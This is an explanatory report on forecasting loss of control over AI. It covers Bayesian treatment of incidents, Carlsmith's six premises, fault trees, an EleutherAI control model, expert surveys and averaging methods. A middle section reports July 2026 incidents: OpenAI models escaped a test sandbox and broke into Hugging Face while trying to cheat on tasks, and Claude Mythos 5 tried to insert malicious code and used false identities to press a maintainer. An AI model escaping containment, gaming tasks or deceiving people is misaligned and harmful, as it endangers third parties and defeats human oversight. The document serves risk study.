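The most direct test is whether progress at Anthropic speeds up again. The index would gain about 29 points in 2027 if it kept to its current trend, as dprkay reads it, and about 44 if the pace doubled steadily over the year. Researchers might only just be able to tell these gains apart, because METR's interval for the past year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks. The test also requires scores for unreleased models, which the public normally cannot see.

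Data from OpenAI could settle the argument over the cause. Progress in its models already accelerated in 2024 because of reasoning, and the catch-up explanation doesn't predict another acceleration. If AI labour is driving progress, OpenAI should speed up again as its models take over more of its research. A second acceleration in 2027, without faster growth in computing power, would be good evidence for METR's interpretation. If only Anthropic stayed fast, nostalgebraist's would be more plausible.

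Observers need to compare AI's share of the research with the pace of progress to find out whether the feedback loop is strong enough for an explosion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures and predicts that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. If that happens and progress stays at about twice the old rate, experiments or computing power are probably holding it back, as Erdil would expect. If progress instead rises to four or five times the old rate, Erdil's position becomes much harder to defend. If Claude is still only assisting human researchers at the end of the year, Kokotajlo was wrong about the date, but the strength of the loop remains unknown.

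Erdil's more concrete predictions for 2027 are less useful for this purpose. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence should expect both too, so these predictions coming true would not favour either side.

A year without full automation would be only modest evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Suppose he gives full automation a 55% chance of happening in 2027 and Erdil would give it 10%, a figure invented for this example. If it happens, the odds that Kokotajlo has the better view rise by a factor of 5.5. If it doesn't, the odds halve, because he gave that outcome 45% and Erdil gave it 90%. A reader who started 2027 thinking the two views equally likely to be better would, after a year without full automation, give Kokotajlo's a one in three chance.

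## Whether control would fail once such AI exists

A forecast of losing control also needs an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of highly capable AI once it exists, and how soon. Opinions on this differ at least as widely as opinions on when such AI will arrive. Christiano's figures for the coming year imply a chance of roughly 30% to 60% given superintelligence, while the LEAP panel's median forecast under rapid progress is compatible with 1% to 5% by 2030. Because there are no past cases, forecasters reason from the behaviour of weaker systems and from models of how control might fail.

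### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products did most of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was that the models were trying to cheat on very difficult test tasks. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information that might help other models. A few declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

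One team at OpenAI had seen early signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what those signs meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring flagged it. OpenAI then stopped the tests and paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had described a separate escape by another unreleased model only a day before it acknowledged this one.

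Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge, who refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

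AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff ended the tests within about an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Unlike the OpenAI models, Mythos 5 did not break out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of its safeguards.

### Warning sign or successful containment

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and experts quoted in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) call it a wake-up call. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

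Later research makes it harder to attribute the attacks to a misunderstanding or to one faulty model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. OpenAI had not removed the behaviour after July. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors, again with some safeguards off.

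People who are less worried can answer that human checks worked. A person rejected the malicious code, companies and governments investigated, and OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost. They can also argue that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face incident, this time using ChatGPT's instructions and software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

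However, a list of known incidents leaves out the ones people missed, so it will always suggest that people notice failures. A search for missed failures is better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring about 2026, but Claude did the closer review of the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so the search could have missed failures that Claude is bad at recognising.

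It is less reassuring about AI capable of taking control, which may be better at hiding and may have a reason to wait. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task and left plenty of traces. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening.

### How far an incident should move a forecast

A high-risk world is one where people would lose control of AI capable of taking it, and a low-risk world is one where they would keep it. By Bayes' rule, an incident raises the estimated chance of a high-risk world only to the extent that the incident is more likely in that world than in a low-risk one. Suppose a reader starts by giving the high-risk world a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The likelihoods below are invented.

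| Chance of such an incident by late 2026 | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% if high-risk, 90% if low-risk | 1 | 20% |
| 90% if high-risk, 60% if low-risk | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% if high-risk, 15% if low-risk | 6 | 60% |

People who see the incident as a warning sign and people who see little news in it disagree mainly about the low-risk figure. There are good reasons to put that figure fairly high, because developers test hacking skills with safeguards off, on tasks that are sometimes impossible, and an AI system that would be safe in ordinary use might still misbehave in those tests. On the other side, AISI did not expect behaviour this severe. But surprise alone does not raise the estimate, because the ratio is still 1 if the incident was equally unexpected in both worlds.

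The containment of the incident is also evidence. Suppose people stop such incidents before serious harm 70% of the time in the high-risk world and 95% of the time in the low-risk one. The ratio for containment is then 0.74. Multiplying it by the incident's ratio of 1.5 gives about 1.1, which brings the reader's estimate to 22%. Both readings of July can therefore be correct, because the incident raises the estimate and the containment lowers it by nearly as much.

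Counting the incidents separately would exaggerate their weight. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's report came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The OpenAI and AISI incidents also had common causes, including hard tasks and reduced safeguards, so after the first, the second was less surprising whether or not control would fail. An incident may also show that AI is more capable than people thought. That is a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner, so it belongs in the forecast of when such AI will arrive.

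### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to divide the risk into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and his numbers are now of historical interest, but many later estimates use the same structure. He argues that AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power, because power helps to achieve goals. A nuclear accident does damage passively, whereas such AI would work against the people trying to contain it. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

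1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power would help it.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. It is much harder to build such AI that never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but that looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the AI in use does seek power, and causes more than $1 trillion of damage.
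5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's figures for the first four premises multiply to about 14%, and his original total was 5%, so he must have given the last two together about 37%. He called the total "highly-unstable".

In 2021, Carlsmith gave 65% to his first premise, that such AI would be feasible by 2070. If he had been certain of it and had changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have risen only from 5% to 7.7% (5% divided by 65%). That figure cannot be used as the risk in the year after such AI arrives, because it includes failures that might take decades.

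### A fault tree with a narrow interval

Engineers have long used similar methods for accidents too rare to count. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and traces the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify a 1975 study of nuclear reactors in the United States as the first large-scale use. They consider the method a poor fit for AI without significant changes, because it requires engineers to specify in advance how a system might fail.

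A preprint from June 2026 nevertheless used a fault tree to estimate the probability of losing control by 2070. It has six threats, including an intelligence explosion, deceptive AI and deliberate misuse. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. For the intelligence explosion, the starting probability is 15% and the barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%:

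0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 1.6%

The six paths add up to about 12.4%. A computer then recalculated the total 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range around its central value. The median result was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

This interval is narrow mainly because the computer drew each input independently. In a typical run some inputs are too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel. The same formula gives about 4% if every input is at the bottom of its range and 30% if every input is at the top. In the real world, the errors are likely to be in the same direction. For example, better alignment techniques are a barrier in three of the six paths, and if they failed against one threat they would probably fail against the others. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving just the six starting probabilities up or down together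 gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%.

The input ranges are themselves judgements. Many come from surveys and from Carlsmith, sometimes by loose inference, and for several the paper notes that no source states the figure directly. The result's agreement with expert opinion is therefore unsurprising and is not independent support. The interval shows how much the answer varies if the six threats, the barriers and the ranges are right. It leaves out the possibility that they are wrong, which is most of the uncertainty.

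### A model of control over time

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has modelled how control might be kept or lost as AI takes over the work of building AI. The model divides this AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Cooperative AI helps people oversee the next generation but also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, which the group calls leakage. Uncooperative AI passes on its tendencies and gets better at evading detection, while people and cooperative AI find and fix bad behaviour. In the model, whether people keep control depends on which side improves faster.

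With the group's central estimates, the uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. The model doesn't convert this share into a probability of losing control. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the model is less informative above it.

Small changes in the inputs produce very different results. Halving the leakage keeps the share just under 10%, while making uncooperative AI only 3% or 4% better at passing on its tendencies leads to a full takeover in the model. Nobody has measured either quantity well. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour carries over to later systems, which is not true today. Its author puts little weight on the results as predictions.

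The model is more useful for thinking about speed. On its central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do, which doubles the pace. The AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, not far short of doubling, so the share would pass 10% roughly around the middle of 2028. In some simulated futures, the share grows much faster. Among those that end with a share above 20%, the fastest quarter reach that level within about five months of AI's contribution matching people's.

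EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* is a simpler account of the model. It proposes using the model to interpret the regular reports of AI misbehaviour. In the simulations, observed misbehaviour is usually higher in futures that go badly, but often only slightly, and every good future has a bad one that looks almost the same. If that is right, a typical incident is not much more likely in a bad future than in a good one (its likelihood ratio is not far above 1).

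### Errors in multiplying steps

When an argument has many steps, small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the overall probability. If one forecaster gives each of six steps 80% and another gives each 90%, their overall probabilities are 26% (0.8⁶) and 53%, a factor of two apart. Forecasters are also reluctant to give a step 98% or 99%, even when they have no particular reason to doubt it, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. One way to check for this is to merge the six steps into two or three and estimate those afresh.

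Another common error is to judge each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be far more capable than its human opponents, in which case each of the six steps has a 95% chance, or only slightly more capable, in which case each has 65%. The average for any one step is 80%, as before. But the chance of all six is

(0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2 = 41%

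instead of 26%. If the first five steps have happened, the AI is probably the more capable kind, and the sixth step now has a 91% chance. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each step depends on others, as a remedy. These networks need many more judgements, and experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated ones.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to losing control. Carlsmith said he was examining one specific worry. His fourth premise is about AI that people have deployed, while the July incidents took place in tests, some of them on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A system that escaped during testing and went on to seize power would not fit his chain neatly. If three independent routes have chances of 5%, 4% and 3%, the chance that at least one leads to a loss of control is 11.5%, more than twice the chance from the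 first route alone.

Adding the probabilities of separate routes can also overstate the risk, because more than one route can happen. The fault-tree preprint adds its six routes as if no two could happen together. Treating them as independent lowers the total only from 12.4% to 11.8%, because the probabilities are small. Steps that depend on one another and routes nobody has thought of can change an estimate far more.

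### Combining arrival and failure

A forecast with a deadline has to combine the chance that capable AI arrives in each year with the chance that people lose control in the time left. In an invented example, AI capable of taking control has a 35% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2028. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that people lose control in the same year, and a 30% chance in total that they lose it by the end of the next year.

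By the end of 2027: 0.35 × 15% = 5.25%

By the end of 2028: 0.35 × 30% + 0.20 × 15% = 13.5%

The 30% already includes the 15%, so adding the two for AI that arrives in 2027 would count the first year twice. The next table halves or doubles one input at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

| Input | If halved: end of 2027, end of 2028 | If doubled: end of 2027, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2027 (35%) | 2.6%, 8.3% | 10.5%, 24% |
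| Arrival in 2028 (20%) | 5.3%, 12% | 5.3%, 16.5% |
| Loss in the arrival year (15%) | 2.6%, 12% | 10.5%, 16.5% |
| Loss by the end of the next year (30%) | 5.3%, 8.3% | 5.3%, 24% |

The calculation for the 2028 forecast multiplies the chance of arrival in 2027 by the chance of losing control by the end of the following year, so the two matter equally. How suddenly control would fail affects the 2027 forecast much more than the 2028 one. Suppose the risk by the end of the year after arrival stays at 30%, but the risk in the arrival year is only 5%, as someone who expects a gradual failure might think. The forecasts are then 1.8% for 2027 and 11.5% for 2028. If the risk in the arrival year is 25% instead, they are 8.8% and 15.5%, which makes the first five times as high and the second only about a third higher.

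The example also assumes that AI arriving in 2027 is no more dangerous than AI arriving in 2028. An earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare, and would probably mean that progress had been faster. If AI that arrives in 2027 carries a 20% risk in its first year and 40% by the end of its second, and AI that arrives in 2028 carries a 10% risk in its first year, the forecasts become 7% for the end of 2027 and 16% for the end of 2028. A reader who had not taken the July incidents into account, and gave them a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the original risks of 15% and 30% to about 21% and 39%. The forecast for the end of 2028 would then rise from 13.5% to about 18%.

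Moderate differences in every input are enough to produce very different forecasts.

| Invented forecaster | Arrival in 2027, in 2028 | Loss in arrival year, by end of next | Forecast for end of 2027, of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5%, 10% | 2%, 5% | 0.1%, 0.45% |
| Worried | 60%, 20% | 30%, 60% | 18%, 42% |

The two forecasters differ by at most a factor of 15 on each input, but their forecasts for the end of 2028 differ by a factor of more than 90. If the sceptic accepted all the worried forecaster's arrival dates, the sceptic's forecast would rise to 3.4%. The worried forecaster's would still be about twelve times higher, entirely because they disagree about what would happen once the AI exists.

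## How wording, choice of respondents and averaging change the figure

Many inputs to step-by-step estimates come from surveys. A survey's result depends partly on how the researchers worded the question, whom they asked and how they combined the answers, but journalists often quote the result as what experts believe. From a single survey, a journalist could truthfully report any of three figures for the risk AI researchers assign to extinction or something similar: 5%, 10% or 16%.

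### Wording

That survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What AI might cause | Deadline | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
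|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second event is a case of the first, because if people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it. Its probability therefore cannot be higher, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more was 47% for the first event and 51% for the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

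The 100-year deadline described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lowered the share of respondents answering at least 10% but left the median at 5%. Either most respondents expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or many paid little attention to the deadline. Nobody asked respondents how they would spread the risk over the century, so the survey gives no forecast for 2027 or 2028.

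All respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question in the table. Assuming that such AI exists should raise the figure, if anything, but having to give a share to the good outcomes as well probably discouraged very high answers.

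Wording changed the forecasts of when AI would arrive even more. The researchers asked half of the respondents how likely AI was to outperform people at every task within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for that chance to reach a given level. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. A question about losing control "by 2028" fixes the date, as the first group's question did, so if the same effect applies, it will produce lower estimates of the risk than asking when the risk will reach 10%.

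Changing "every task" to "every occupation" in a question about when machines could outperform human workers moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents thought about particular jobs before answering the occupation question.

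A figure can also change meaning when it is reported. The 23% used above as LEAP's chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 came from asking experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to events. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as a plain probability, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two differ because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be sure that most would not. The estimate of about 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 treats the 23% as a probability, so it is rougher than it looks.

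### Respondents

In 2023, AI Impacts tried to reach a broad group by emailing about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those with working addresses took part.

People who fear AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed AI safety researchers did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who did not respond, because these respondents also chose to take part. Bias could also have lowered the figure. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risks. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may include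 too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these answers are two years old and predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

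In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, including AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The published results cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, so the response rate is unclear. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

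Unlike AI Impacts' question, this one counted every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans like today's no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

The self-selection discussed earlier could alone produce much of the gap between the two groups. In an invented example, 80% of all AI researchers put the risk at 2% and 20% put it at 40%, which gives a mean of 9.6%. If the worried researchers are ten times as likely to go into AI safety, they make up 71% of that field. The field's mean is then 29% and its median 40%, even though nobody in it knows anything the other researchers don't. A high average among people who work on AI safety is therefore not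 evidence that they understand the risk better than other researchers, though they may well do so.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience survey at Harvard University that used an adapted version of AI Impacts' first question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' figure. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to more than two years of AI progress, the use of answer ranges instead of free numbers, and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question. With that word added, respondents were probably forecasting for a world where nobody slows AI down.

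In the Delphi study mentioned earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harm by late 2030, a much nearer deadline. They ran the study in three rounds in late 2025. Many of the experts are co-authors of the paper, though they gave their ratings anonymously. Their highest mean probability of a catastrophe was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific protections. This category includes deliberate misuse and accidents as well as AI acting against people's wishes, so losing control accounts for only part of the 21.5%.

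| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added | None | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
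| International AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe, such as a $100 billion loss | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last row has the nearest deadline and the mildest event. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe. For example, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million deaths, which also count as catastrophic. They also say their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

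The study's 24 risks overlap as well, so nobody should combine them as if they were separate. As well as the 18 risks at 10% or more, the experts put the other six above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) = 89%

An AI-designed biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, however, so the true total could be far lower.

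### Averaging

The 5% median and the 16.2% mean for AI researchers come from the same 1,321 answers to the same question. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up but barely affects the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) repeats both figures for comparison, using these answers from 2023 rather than a new poll of researchers.

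Forecasters also use a third average, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds of all *n* people together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back:

odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*), P = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose four people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is halfway between the middle two, or 5.5%. The mean is 61.1% / 4 = 15.3%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1, and the fourth root of their product is 0.0326, or a probability of 3.2%. The highest of these three averages is nearly five times the lowest. A change in one person's estimate also affects each average differently.

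| Four forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 90% | 5.5% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The median best describes what a typical respondent believes. It is also the safest choice when some people misread the question or answer carelessly, since a few absurd answers barely change it. But it doesn't show how high the estimates above it are. If everyone above the median doubled their estimate, the median of a large survey would stay the same.

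The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the four people has the correct probability but who has no idea which. Each person then has a 25% chance of being right, and the rules of probability give exactly the mean. This reasoning fits a dispute between two views of the world, such as the one between the sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 collaboration. But one overconfident person can dominate the mean.

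The geometric mean of odds suits careful forecasters who each have some useful information and whose errors are about equally likely to be a factor of three too high or too low. It also gives the same result whether people update by Bayes' rule before or after averaging. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the four people's combined probability is 8.9% either way. With the ordinary mean, it is 25.8% if they update first and 35.1% if they average first.

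This method gives a lot of influence to anyone who answers close to zero. In the second row of the table, one person's move from 0.1% to 0.001% cuts the result by two thirds, although that person may not have thought about the difference. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Some respondents to AI Impacts' question answered 0% and others answered 100%, so anyone applying the method to that survey would first have to decide how to change those answers.

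Taking the geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for a small group of practised forecasters. In 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. They combined these using the geometric mean of odds and published the result, 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the mean 17.3%.

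Averaging cannot remove disagreement about what event is being forecast. The forecaster who answered 40% gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. But these figures included wars fought with AI, and another member was unsure whether such wars belonged in the question. The 9.7% may therefore combine forecasts of two different events, neither of which is loss of control.

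### Agreement among language models

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' first question, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The models' median was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When asked for the most likely main cause if the outcome occurred, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers.

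The models that gave the 241 estimates learned from much of the same text, including published surveys and well-known people's figures, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. The similarity of their estimates is therefore not strong evidence for a risk of about 10%. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities appear in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the estimates are probably not independent.

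A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, then *n* estimates are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about 9.6 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but if the models mostly repeat what people have written, it is high, and adding another thousand models would hardly help.

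An AI model that repeats published estimates would give a figure of about 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 40%. Its answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and by Bayes' rule it should barely change a reader's estimate. The evidence could become less independent over time if people cite the models' answers and developers train new models on what those people write.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models simply repeating published figures. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for models costing $16 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At the highest reasoning settings, the models' best estimates barely changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. Perhaps capable models' estimates reflect real information about their abilities, or these models may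 have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers withhold published figures from the training data. Until someone runs that test, the models' 10% adds very little to the human estimates it probably comes from.

A single answer from a chatbot is even less useful, because only about half of the variation among single answers came from consistent differences between models and settings. The rest came from differences between runs.

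### Round numbers and small probabilities

People who give a probability without calculating it usually choose a round number, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%. Someone who believes the risk is about 7% would then say 5% or 10%. Rounding matters little near 50%, but it can multiply a small probability. If 100 people all believe the risk is 0.1%, but half write 0% and half write 1%, their mean answer is 0.5%, five times what they believe.

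AI Impacts considers the possibility that respondents who say 5% really mean something like 0.01%. Grace and colleagues quote a result from the researchers behind the XPT that gives some reason to take this seriously. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events and their odds.

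The lower answers are not necessarily better. Examples can show people how small 0.1% is, but a list of very unlikely events can also suggest that the people asking expect a tiny number. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although those who already considered the risk high may have been more inclined to think about it. Rounding also cannot easily explain why 38% to 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, answered 10% or more.

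People find it hard to tell 0.1% from 1%, mainly because experience rarely teaches them the difference. Over 300 separate occasions, an event with a 1% chance each time has a 95% chance of happening at least once, while one with a 0.1% chance has a 26% chance. Someone who has seen only 20 such occasions will probably have seen neither event, and will remember both as things that don't happen. Coin tosses give a better feel for the numbers, since the chance of seven heads in a row is about 0.8% and the chance of ten in a row is about 0.1%. A forecaster who puts the risk of losing control by 2028 at 0.1% should be as surprised if it happens as they would be to toss ten heads in a row.

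Even experienced forecasters can struggle to settle on a probability. One of Samotsvety's forecasters admitted to moving between 0.2% and 20% on the question about AI, and joked about taking a geometric average of these moods, which would be roughly 2%. This person's estimates varied by a factor of 100, while the highest and lowest of the six forecasts differed by a factor of 40.

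## What forecasters' past accuracy on AI shows

When forecasts of the same event differ by a factor of 40, one way to choose between them is to compare the forecasters' past accuracy. Nobody has a record of forecasting loss of control of AI, so the evidence has to come from forecasts on related questions, such as how fast AI would improve, how it would affect the economy, and when it would first break into somebody else's computers.

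Neither superforecasters nor AI researchers have an obvious claim to be trusted on these questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they kept predicting such events well for several years. AI researchers know the technology better, but Grace and colleagues know of no unusual forecasting skill among those they surveyed, and saw signs that the researchers' answers were inaccurate.

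### Forecasts of AI progress since early 2025

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. It would have been a good rule to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

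| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
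| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd is a member of the LEAP panel. His forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most other members', so most of the panel was further off than he was. He chose the questions and graded all the forecasts, including his own, but the errors are so large that choosing different questions would not remove them.

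Some forecasts were too low, but most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue is now a large exception among the economic indicators. Still, these results give some support both to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and to those who expect society to change slowly.

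The experts' lead over superforecasters is recent. In a 2021 contest organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they did so again in a follow-up for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more.

One group of forecasters who were unusually worried about AI predicted 2025 more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for hacking tasks (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for fixing software faults (88%, against a result of 80.9%). They also expected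 about half the revenue that AI companies earned, and about three times as much public concern as surveys found.

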